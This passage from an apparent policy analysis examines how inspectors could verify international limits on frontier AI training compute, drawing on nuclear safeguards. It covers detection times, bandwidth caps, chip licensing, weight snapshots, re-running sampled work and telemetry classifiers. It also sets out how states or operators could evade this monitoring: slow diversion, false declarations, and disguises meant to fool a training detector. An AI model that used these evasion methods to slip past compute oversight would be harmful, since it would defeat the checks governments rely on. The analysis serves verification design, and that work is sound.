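Many recent gains have come after pre-training, for example from the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics tests as if their developers had used about ten times more training compute. It warns that developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

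Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so its compute can count toward an SQ for training. Larger runs are easier to notice. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth in reinforcement learning compute for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. A short run of reinforcement learning on strong open weights is harder for inspectors to detect, so a separate, lower limit for post-training makes sense, however difficult it is to enforce.

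A reasoning model can become more capable by computing for longer, but inference, the work of running a finished model, does not count toward a training limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute a model needs for each answer by a factor of ten if they use 10 to 100 times more in training. If the tradeoff also works in reverse, a violator could train a model with 10^24 FLOP or less and match one trained with 10^25 FLOP by using ten times as much compute on each answer.

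A larger training SQ would not help with this, and a smaller one would help only until violators used even more compute for inference. Inspectors would need a separate limit on inference, probably on the compute a model may use for one task, because inference leaves no finished product whose total compute they could add up. Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This seems plausible for a model that needs enormous amounts of compute to solve one hard problem. It is less reassuring if the model can automate AI research, because its discoveries would lower the training SQ for everyone who learned of them.

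### Compute as a substitute for capability

The number of operations is a poor measure of danger, as critics of compute thresholds argue. A developer with better data can overtake one that used far more compute, and the 61-fold gap between developers is larger than the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which asked experts about 98 statements, found them divided on the role of compute thresholds, though they generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes.

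Unlike the alternatives, training compute is something developers can estimate before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, defends compute thresholds only as one of the best ways now available to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. That is enough for a law under which crossing the threshold leads to a safety evaluation, but an agreement that treats an undeclared run as a violation needs a stronger justification for its threshold, because the threshold alone decides which runs count.

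The most direct alternative is a capability trigger, which applies the rules to a model once it passes a test, such as completing a research project without help. This measures the abilities that governments fear. But inspectors can only test a model that already exists and that somebody has shown them, so a capability trigger cannot reveal a secret training run. By the time a test shows that a model falls under the rules, its developer may already have copied it.

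A company-level trigger would apply to a developer's total compute or spending, not to each model. California already uses revenue to decide which developers have additional duties. Under such a trigger, inspectors would not have to decide which experiments belong to which run, and a company could not avoid the trigger by dividing its work among several models. The total would also cover experiments, which use more compute than the final runs. But a large total might consist entirely of harmless work, and a secret government programme has no published accounts.

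Capability tests could still help set the SQ. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body may test new models in secure conditions to update the compute limits. If tests showed that a declared model trained with 5×10^23 FLOP had the named capability, inspectors would know that an SQ of 10^24 was too high, and could lower it before looking for the same capability in undeclared runs.

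## Sudden diversion of a large cluster and the time left to detect it

Dividing an SQ for compute by a cluster's speed gives the time a violator would need to use that much compute. A thief can carry off four cans of plutonium in one trip, but a cluster performs FLOP at a limited rate, so even the most abrupt diversion takes some time, though not much on a large cluster.

In a sudden diversion, an operator could switch all or most of a declared cluster to a forbidden run and hope to finish before anyone noticed. Or a government could expel the inspectors, keep the chips and train whatever it liked. The other parties would know about an expulsion at once, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But the other parties might have only until the run finished to react.

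### Time to each threshold

**time to threshold = threshold ÷ (chips diverted × peak speed × utilization)**

For H100s at 40% utilization, this gives:

| Chips diverted | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 50,000 | 84 minutes | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 (the reference cluster) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
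| 1 million | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Within a working day, the reference cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold Scher and colleagues set for their ban on training. Nuclear conversion times, by comparison, range from about a week to a year.

Monthly inspections on known dates could miss all four runs. A violator who started as the inspectors left would reach 10^26 FLOP just before they came back. Unannounced visits would do better, but only against the longest run. If they came at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of at least one visit during a run would be

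**1 − e^(−run length ÷ 30 days)**

The chance that inspectors arrive during the run is 62% for the 29-day run, 9% for the three-day run and 1% for the seven-hour run. To have a 90% chance, they would have to come every 30 hours on average for the three-day run and every three hours for the seven-hour run, which would be close to a permanent presence at the site. A later visit could still uncover a gap in the chip-hour records, but by then the operator could have copied the weights.

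### The equivalent of conversion time

An estimate of conversion time for compute should assume, as nuclear estimates do, that the violator has finished its preparations and already has the data and code. The estimate then covers the training run, any failures along the way, post-training and deployment.

The time left for detection excludes preparation, which can take a long time, because collecting data and testing code need little compute and a company does the same things for permitted models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing for a faster start. A government that planned to expel the inspectors could also prepare in advance. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal such plans, but chip accounts probably would not.

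Experiments should give more warning because, according to Epoch AI, final runs take up less than half of companies' R&D compute spending. If a violator's experiments needed at least as much compute as the final run, a project with a 10^25 FLOP final run would occupy the reference cluster for at least six days instead of three. But shares of spending don't show how long each stage takes or in what order the stages happen. A violator could also run any experiments it needed as declared research during the year before the diversion.

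Hardware failures would add some delay. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 48 a day on the reference cluster and 140 over a run of 10^25 FLOP. If each one stopped the whole cluster for five minutes, the run would take three and a half days. The same failures occur in legitimate runs, so they would not help inspectors detect a diversion.

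Post-training may take longer, but developers publish too little about it to support an estimate. Much of it also looks like ordinary commercial use from outside, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Deployment gives the least warning. One terabyte of weights crosses a 100 Gbit/s link in 80 seconds, and a few chips may be enough to run the model, so inspectors might first learn of the deployment from what somebody did with the model.

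Without better evidence, an inspectorate should plan on having little more time to detect a sudden diversion than the length of the run, which is hours or days for most of the thresholds under discussion.

### Whether anyone can estimate breakout time

Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that this idea does not carry over to AI. Analysts can calculate nuclear breakout time from a state's uranium stockpile and enrichment plants, then set the frequency of inspections to match. AI has no mature science of prediction. New capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and the relation between training compute and performance is poorly understood, so nobody would know how often to inspect.

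The argument conflates two quantities. The time a known cluster needs to perform 10^25 FLOP is simple arithmetic, probably simpler than the enrichment calculation. But nobody knows whether 10^25 FLOP is enough for the capability that governments fear. Setting the limit low, as Scher and colleagues do, allows for this uncertainty but shortens the time available for detection. A safety margin of ten cuts the three days on the reference cluster to seven hours.

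The estimate would also go out of date quickly. If algorithms improved threefold in a year and the violator's compute doubled every six months, the time needed to reach the same capability would fall twelvefold over that year, from three days to about six hours. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse are therefore right that nobody can dependably estimate the breakout time for a capability no model has yet shown. But for a large cluster, this uncertainty hardly affects the inspection schedule, because three days and six hours are both too short for periodic visits.

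Their own solution is to have the hardware block forbidden work. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check the instructions going in and out, and could refuse to continue a training run past a compute limit. Ammann helped propose this design, which nobody has yet built at scale. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for testing in under two years and could be fitted to existing chips.

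### Continuous monitoring

Until such hardware exists, inspectors would have to stay on site or leave instruments there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a regime as technically sufficient to prevent violations if every chip sits in a monitored facility and inspectors have ongoing physical access. *Article VII* of one draft treaty lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the possible methods.

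Measurement error matters much less for a sudden diversion than for a slow one. If the operator of the reference cluster stopped all declared work, 100,000 chip-hours would go unexplained in the first hour. Even if the hourly balance had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the discrepancy would be ten sigma. The delay in detection comes from the time staff take to confirm an alarm. If data reached the inspectorate hourly but confirmation took a day, the violator would already have performed 3.4×10^24 FLOP.

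An operator could also pass off the forbidden run as an approved one, and the compute accounts would still balance. Inspectors would then need to check the workload itself. An outside power meter might help them recognize training, though *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested its method only on synthetic data.

### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

Large training runs need fast links between chips because copies of the model on different chips have to exchange updates continually. Inference needs much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart would therefore divide a cluster into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, they estimate that training sends 131 GB per second out of each group, while inference needs about 85 kB per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

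Training methods that use less bandwidth could narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, to 13 MB/s, and set the limit about a hundred times lower, at 125 kB/s, to make training take 100 times as long. On the reference cluster, 10^25 FLOP would take about ten months instead of three days. The limit would not stop small runs, since a single group of 128 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in 23 days without sending data outside the group.

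At 125 kB/s, loading the model would take 75 days, so the operator would have to open the fast link from time to time. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that inspectors can check with cameras and random visits. They also suggest enclosures that block radio signals, to prevent hidden links.

#### What the 2026 prototype tested

In April 2026 Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limits would prevent frontier training but permit other heavy computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, supply a first piece of it. Under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher, they built a small prototype with four Nvidia A100s, an older chip, in two servers joined by an Ethernet link. They measured the traffic between the servers:

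| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Occasional bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

An alarm threshold of 1 MB/s separated training from inference in all these tests. It also detected DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts of traffic still exceeded the threshold. The only inference traffic above the threshold came from loading the model, which an agreement could handle with an exception or a trusted server.

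A hard limit of 1 MB/s looks weaker than an alarm set at the same level. At that rate, 100 GB takes about 28 hours to transfer, while the ordinary run moved 10 TB at roughly 2 GB/s in less than an hour and a half. By this rough arithmetic, the limit would slow low-communication training about 20-fold, not 100-fold. The 125 kB/s limit would slow it about 160-fold, but it would also interfere with generating images. An agreement that permitted image services would therefore need the alarm as well as a limit.

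Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their work a starting point. They did not test reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, and both may need far less traffic than ordinary training. They also left out experiments and non-AI work such as weather simulation. Production clusters use many more chips, larger models and more complicated ways of dividing the work than their tests did. The most serious limitation is that the monitor was software running on the inspected party's own machines, which they admit makes it trivial to fake. The results support the idea that training and inference look different on a network, but they do not yet show that inspectors could rely on the difference against a hostile government.

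### Licences, disconnected chips and remote shutdown

Bandwidth limits would do much less against expulsion. Scher and Thiergart concede that a state leaving the agreement could easily replace the networking equipment, so the delay would last only as long as the rewiring. If technicians restored 50 groups a day, they would finish the reference cluster's 780 or so groups in 16 days, and the first groups could start training before the last were ready.

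Chips that need permission to run would be harder to take back. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes offline licensing, in which each chip holds a licence that an authority has to renew periodically. In a version from the research organization RAND that Ansari cites, a chip falls to 1% of its performance when the licence expires, so the length of the licence limits how much computation a violator can do before the slowdown. On the reference cluster, a 30-day licence would allow 10^26 FLOP, a one-week licence 2.4×10^25 and a one-day licence 3.4×10^24. After expiry, another 10^25 FLOP would take about ten months.

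A remote shutdown could work faster, but the chip's owner could block the command by unplugging the network cable. A licence expires without any command. Either system would give somebody power over another country's computers, and Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. However, the violator's own government could veto a shutdown if its approval were required. If licence renewal needed both governments' consent, either could let the other's licences lapse, even in a dispute unrelated to AI.

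Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states check them. An inspector can verify that a chip has no power without learning anything about models or data, and reconnecting a large cluster would be hard to hide. States would lose all the inference those chips could have provided, so they would probably accept this only for surplus chips or in a crisis.

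### Detecting a breach and having time to respond

An alarm is useful only if somebody can still act on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites an American assessment of verification for START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, that distinguished collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. For a pause in AI development, Gan turns this into a condition:

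**detection delay + response delay < catch-up time**

Catch-up time is how long a country that secretly resumed development would need to match a rival that had stopped. In Gan's illustrative model, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated a year in, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months if it cheated at the start.

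These windows are much longer than the three days on the reference cluster because they include the research needed to reach the frontier. A violator who already knew the method would need only the run and the work after it. Gan's figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates. The model also assumes that catching up with the leader is itself decisive, although in the same scenario the original leader still reaches the final level of capability first.

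In the model, deterrence and protection need different standards. With Gan's assumed payoffs, a 32% chance of detection within the window is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To hold that to 5%, inspectors would have to detect a violation within four months on average at the start of the pause, and within two months on average two years into the pause.

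Any delay in responding uses up part of the same window. In Gan's main example, which assumes an immediate response, cooperation remains worthwhile only while the window is at least 6.9 months. If a government took more than about five months to restart its own programme, the agreement would fail that test from the start. The compliant side would also need to still have its chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at about four months, and the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale at 12 months. A state that had dismantled its clusters could not catch up with one that had expelled the inspectors and kept its clusters intact.

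Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would speed up the response by placing each side's chips within the other's reach. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so a government that broke the agreement could lose the chips it had hoped to use. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the host countries have their own interests and that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. In a crisis, a government might strike first because it feared losing its own chips, and with only days to judge an alarm, it would have little chance to find out whether the alarm was false.

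## Slow diversion from declared data centres

To avoid the alarms that a sudden diversion would set off, a violator can take a small share of a declared cluster for months. In a protracted diversion of compute, these shares add up to a significant quantity (SQ) over an accounting period, which is one year in the examples here. Chip-time cannot be stored, but a developer can save the weights of a half-trained model after each session and resume training from them in the next. The work done in the diverted hours therefore accumulates in the weights, as stolen plutonium would in a hidden store.

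On a large cluster the shares are small. The reference cluster performs about 1.25×10^27 FLOP a year, so a violator would need to take:

| Undeclared run | Share of a year's output | Chips, if taken full-time | Time per day, if taken from the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | 80 | 69 seconds |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | 800 | 12 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | 8,000 | 1.9 hours |

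### What inspectors could detect on one cluster

To set an alarm threshold for unaccounted compute, inspectors need to know its standard deviation, the equivalent of sigma-MUF. No inspectorate has kept a compute balance, so there is no operating experience from which to estimate it. The calculations here first assume a standard deviation of 1% of the year's output, the figure the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant, and then one of 0.1%.

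With a single test at the end of the year and a false-alarm probability of 5%, the 3.3-sigma rule gives

**detectable loss = 3.3 × 1% × 1.25×10^27 ≈ 4.1×10^25 FLOP**

With an error of 0.1%, the detectable loss falls to 4.1×10^24 FLOP. The chance of an alarm for each undeclared run is:

| Undeclared run | Error of 1% | Error of 0.1% | Error needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 6% | 20% | 0.024% |
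| 10^25 FLOP | 20% | almost 100% | 0.24% |
| 10^26 FLOP | almost 100% | almost 100% | 2.4% |

An error of 1% would be small enough to enforce a limit at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft agreement, the test would be almost useless, because a false alarm would be nearly as likely as a true one. Closing the balance every month and testing the series of balances would help if the diversion began partway through the year, but a steady diversion from the first day looks like a bias in the measurements, as it did in the model reprocessing plant.

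### What a national fleet does to the error

China held roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, which is about ten reference clusters. The effect of adding up ten balances depends on whether their errors are related. As in a plutonium plant, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of clusters if the errors are independent, and with the number itself if inspectors make the same mistake everywhere. With an assumed error of 1% on each cluster:

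| Fleet | Detectable loss, independent errors (FLOP) | Detectable loss, shared error (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cluster | 4.1×10^25 | 4.1×10^25 |
| 10 clusters | 1.3×10^26 | 4.1×10^26 |
| 100 clusters | 4.1×10^26 | 4.1×10^27 |

With an error of 0.1%, every figure would be a tenth as large. With independent errors, the detectable share falls from 3.3% for one cluster to 1% for ten. But an SQ is an absolute amount, and the detectable amount rises with fleet size in both columns. Inspectors would almost certainly notice a run of 10^26 FLOP on one cluster. If a government spread the same run over ten clusters, the chance of an alarm would be 81% with independent errors and 20% with a shared one.

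An error shared across clusters seems the more likely kind, because inspectors would probably apply the same assumptions about utilization and energy use to every cluster with the same chips. They could reduce this error by timing pieces of real work separately at each site.

### Where the error comes from

Utilization is probably the largest source of error. In the earlier example, inspectors assumed 50% utilization and the operator reached 40%, which left a fifth of the honest work unexplained. An assumed error of 1% is far more optimistic. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from records of similar jobs on similar clusters or, more precisely, from a theoretical model of the job, but they expect significant uncertainty to remain. Some services also have good reasons to run inefficiently. For example, an operator may sacrifice total output to reply to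 customers faster.

Failures and restarts add to the uncertainty. At the failure rate used earlier, the reference cluster would stop about 48 times a day and lose four hours if each stop lasted five minutes. If inspectors allowed five minutes per stop but the average was four and a half, they would excuse 24 minutes a day in which the chips could have worked. Over a year, that is 1.7% of the time, or about 2×10^25 FLOP. After a restart, the chips also have to repeat any work done since the developer last saved the weights, and the declared total for the run does not include this repeated work.

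Idle time is easy to confirm when a chip is switched off, but harder when the chip holds a finished model and is waiting for customer requests, because demand changes from hour to hour. If inspectors overestimate idle time by one percentage point, they wrongly count another 1.25×10^25 FLOP a year as unused.

#### Operations that chips repeat

Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and takes about twice as many operations. Chips can save memory by discarding results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. If they repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about four operations for every three that training would otherwise require.

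This matters to inspectors who estimate the number of operations from physical measurements. Baker and colleagues would have them compare the estimate with

**operations explained = operations the declared model requires × allowed ratio of performed to required operations**

If inspectors allow a ratio of 4/3 and the operator finds a way to avoid repeating the forward pass, a quarter of the measured operations could go to undeclared work. If they allow no repetition, an honest operator who repeats the forward pass will be unable to account for a quarter of the measured operations. Baker and colleagues propose fixing a conservative ratio in advance and requiring operators to stay within it. The strictest version would forbid repetition, which would make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally involves no such repetition.

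#### Readings that fit more than one job

Power readings may fit several explanations. In an example adapted from Baker and colleagues, the readings from one server are consistent with either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, while those from a second are consistent with either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. In fact the first server did 200 units of B and the second did 200 of A, so half of the work was undeclared. Inspectors can notice that the declared arrangement is wasteful, since swapping the two jobs would have produced twice as much of both. They could therefore require operators to declare a roughly efficient combination.

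### Declared work that nobody did

The violator described so far leaves the diverted hours unexplained and relies on measurement error to hide them. A violator could also fill the gap with false declarations, a method similar to what the IAEA calls "diversion into D". The balance would then show no discrepancy, and inspectors would have to find the false entries.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to exaggerate declared work and a response to each:

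| False claim | Response |
|---|---|
| The operator counts the same job, or nearly the same job, more than once | Search for near-duplicates and allow only a few, since an honest operator would reuse stored results |
| The declared program contains calculations that the operator never ran and the result does not need | Examine the code, and check whether the model performs as well as its declared compute would suggest |
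| The operator predicts a model's answers by some cheaper method instead of running it | Require intermediate results as well as answers |

They consider the second method, overstating declared work, the hardest to counter. A program can contain useless steps that look like part of the calculation, and performance doesn't track compute closely enough to reveal a small exaggeration. On the reference cluster, overstating declared work by 0.8% would hide a run of 10^25 FLOP.

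### Sampling chips

Inspectors can also look for direct evidence of an undeclared run on the chips, without relying on the balance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of this idea. At random moments, each chip's built-in control software would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory and keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. Developers would record the data, settings and intermediate weights of every training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and check that a declared run produced those weights. They would also examine the chips for tampering.

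To detect a run with probability *p*, they would have to inspect this many chips in each monitoring period:

**s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)**

Here *H* is the compute threshold, *a* is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days and *C* is the number of chips the operator owns. *H* ÷ *aTC* is therefore the smallest share of the chips that could finish the work in time. Each chip takes an average of *f* snapshots a day over a monitoring period of *Tm* days, so the term with *e* is the chance that a chip takes at least one snapshot during the period.

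This example uses the reference cluster, with a threshold *H* of 10^25 FLOP, a run lasting a year, inspections every 30 days and one snapshot per chip every ten days. Shavit cautiously assumes that the violator runs each chip at peak speed. Inspectors would then need to check 63 chips a month for a 90% chance of detection, or 628 if the threshold were 10^24 FLOP. Snapshots from the first *H* operations don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there, so the 90% chance is guaranteed only for runs of at least twice the threshold. To guarantee the same chance for a run that totals 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to halve *H* and check about 126 chips a month.

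A slow run helps the violator very little under this scheme. It uses fewer chips at a time, but inspectors have more months to find one of them, and Shavit calculates that the chance of escaping detection rises by less than 5%. Spreading the run thinly over the cluster would make detection easier. After a month, about 2,400 chips will hold evidence if all 100,000 spend 0.8% of their time on the hidden run, compared with about 760 if 800 chips work on it full-time.

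Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. Finding a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit expected a stock of that size, equivalent to 30 million H100s, to be several years away. The world already had the equivalent of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

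Shavit notes that many chips in use lack the security features the scheme needs, and that officials may be unable to find some of these chips. There was also no reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from the snapshots. Exempting 1% of the reference cluster would free 1,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

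### Re-running a sample of the work

Much of the later research is on how to check declared work without trusting the chips that ran it. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun random samples of the work on one of the small, jointly secured clusters described earlier. For training, inspectors would start from one saved set of weights and check whether the declared data and code produce the next saved set. For inference, they would rerun a sample of customers' queries on the declared model.

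If a violator covers a run of 10^25 FLOP with invented work, about 0.8% of the declarations from a fully used reference cluster are false. Inspectors who always recognize a false piece would need to re-run 287 pieces to have a 90% chance of finding one. If each piece took 1,000 chip-hours, the year's checks would occupy about 33 H100s. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would need to re-run 2,877 pieces, which would occupy about 330 H100s, or 0.3% of a cluster of 100,000 chips. Unlike the balance, these checks do not require inspectors to estimate utilization to a fraction of a per cent.

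Recognizing a false piece is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Someone could join records of different training runs, so that almost every piece is genuine and only the few joins are false. Random samples would probably miss the joins, so inspectors would need a quick test they could apply to every piece. A developer might also write a program that copies in weights prepared beforehand instead of calculating them. Requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data makes such deceptions much harder, but Baker and colleagues report only limited experiments and do not rule out new attacks.

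Honest work may also give slightly different results when repeated, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions can change. If inspectors accept approximate matches, a violator can hide information in the permitted differences. MIRI reports that one of its researchers, Naci Cankaya, has shown how to avoid this for inference. Most of the apparent randomness comes from how a developer arranges hardware and software, and an inspector who knows the arrangement can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware. Training still needs a separate solution.

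Re-running declared work can show that it took place, but the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors would still have to compare the declared work with the cluster's capacity.

### Proving that memory and chips are occupied

Inspectors could limit undeclared work by having chips fill their spare memory with random numbers that take time to generate from a starting value the inspectors know. They would then request a few of the numbers at unpredictable moments. A chip that has stored the numbers can return them at once, while one that has used the memory for something else must generate them again and will respond late. The inspectors can check the responses by calculating the correct numbers from the starting value.

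The test would have to cover almost all of the memory. In a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each, a hidden 1 GB model would occupy only 0.005% of the memory. The H100s in the reference cluster have 80 GB each, or 8 million GB in total, so an error of 0.1% would leave 8,000 GB unaccounted for. That is eight times the size of a leading open model's weights, though it would be scattered across the chips in pieces of 80 MB, which would make training very awkward.

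Inspectors could check for diverted computing capacity by re-running a sample of the declared requests, measuring how much chip-time and memory each one needs, and checking whether all the requests together would keep the cluster busy. This would replace an assumption about utilization with a measurement, which could considerably reduce the error in their accounting. The measurement would still have some error, especially if the inspectors' hardware or software differed from the operator's.

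### Power, traffic and telemetry

External instruments are easier to add to existing chips than new security features, but they provide less precise information. A few power meters could cover a building, but they would also measure the cooling, so inspectors would have to subtract its power use. Metering each chip would avoid this problem but require millions of devices worldwide. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. They expect this to hold mainly in the early years, before better methods and larger clusters make small shares more dangerous.

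Network readings can reveal the traffic between groups of chips, as in the tests with bandwidth limits. MIRI also describes a proposal to put a recording device on every cable entering or leaving a data centre. The device would remove hidden signals and store fingerprints of the data elsewhere. Inspectors could later ask the owner to send selected inputs again and confirm that the fingerprints match, without seeing the data. This would make it harder to get the results of an undeclared run out of the data centre.

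#### Recognizing training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself, can reveal training that someone is trying to disguise. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from each chip, none of which exposes the model or its data: how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent to and received from the host computer.

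The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to decide whether each 30-second stretch was training. It was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

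The harder test was a contest over five rounds. In each one, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. They also measured how well it recognized a disguise that they had left out of its training:

| Type of disguise | Detected before any retraining | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
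| Using less memory or imitating other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Dividing the work among up to eight chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Attacks by someone who has studied the classifier | – | 43–87% |

The classifier always detected a disguise once it had been trained on examples of it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that defenders have a lasting advantage because the backward pass always takes extra energy. A violator can spread out this energy use or train less, but cannot eliminate it.

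The results are encouraging for finding large training jobs, but less so for slow diversion. Suppose the reference cluster runs only inference, except for 800 chips secretly used for training. At the published error rates, the classifier would flag about 790 of those chips and about 3,000 of the chips running inference. If the false flags fell at random, the 800 would soon stand out over repeated checks, because the classifier would flag them nearly every time. But if one kind of inference regularly looked like training, the classifier would keep flagging the chips running it too. A change in the mix of inference work that raised the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to 3.8% would add about as many flags as the hidden training run.

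A violator could also spread the training over every chip. In the tests with a stated ratio, the disguises mixed one part training with at most 20 parts inference. A run that took 0.8% of each chip's time would be mixed with more than 120 parts other work, and the experiments do not show whether the classifier would detect it. The lowest result in the table, 43%, came from a related case, heavily diluted fine-tuning of a kind that changes only a few weights.

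The experiments were also limited to at most eight Nvidia chips at a time, and none of the attackers wrote their own low-level chip software. The classifier needs genuine readings, so the chips would need a protected way to take measurements and sign them before sending them to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart had earlier thought it would be difficult to classify a determined state's work from simple readings such as power. They expected better results if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code, because inspectors could then train a classifier on correctly labelled examples from the same cluster.

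Combining telemetry with an external power meter would help detect some disguises. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the machine drew 68–80 watts more than its AI chip reported. Several disguises raised this gap to 180–230 watts because they made the computer's main processor work hard to conceal the AI chip's activity.

### Whether accounting for 95% is enough

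Governments might accept a larger error if they wanted only to slow AI development. One researcher argued in 2026 that inspectors could slow training substantially if they accounted for more than 95% of the computation on a developer's declared chips. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. Inference needs little communication, so a developer could run it secretly on declared clusters while updating the weights at a hidden site.

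The 95% figure assumes that hidden sites might hold about 5% of the developer's chips. If inspectors leave no more than another 5% unexplained on the declared clusters, the developer gains little from diverting computing power there. If intelligence agencies could show that hidden sites held only 1%, inspectors would need to account for 99% by the same reasoning. The researcher thought it would also be enough either to erase the chips' memory every few minutes or to re-run outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data. At the time, he knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards.

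The 95% standard is much easier to meet than a limit based on an SQ. Inspectors could detect a 5% loss with 95% probability if their error was about 1.5%, by the 3.3-sigma rule. The standard would also slow a violator, who would need about 19 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP with only 5% of the reference cluster, instead of 29 days with all of it.

But 5% of the reference cluster's output is about 6×10^25 FLOP a year. That is six times the EU's threshold and 60 times the limit on training in MIRI's draft, which the violator could reach in six days. On ten such clusters, the unexplained 5% would come to 6×10^26 FLOP a year, more than the largest training runs by the estimate given earlier. To keep undeclared work below a fixed limit, inspectors would have to account for much more:

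| Limit on undeclared compute per year | One reference cluster | Ten reference clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 92% | 99.2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 99.2% | 99.92% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 99.92% | 99.992% |

The 95% standard could therefore be enough for an agreement that aims to slow development but not for one that bans training above a fixed amount of compute. Even the slowdown might not last, as the researcher guessed that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that avoid the restrictions, or less if AI systems did much of the research. The unexplained 5% on one cluster would also be enough each year for about 60 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, which might reveal methods that need less compute. An agreement with a fixed threshold could set its allowance for unexplained compute in FLOP per year for the whole country, so that the percentage inspectors must account for would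 rise as the country added chips.

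## Training spread over many small clusters

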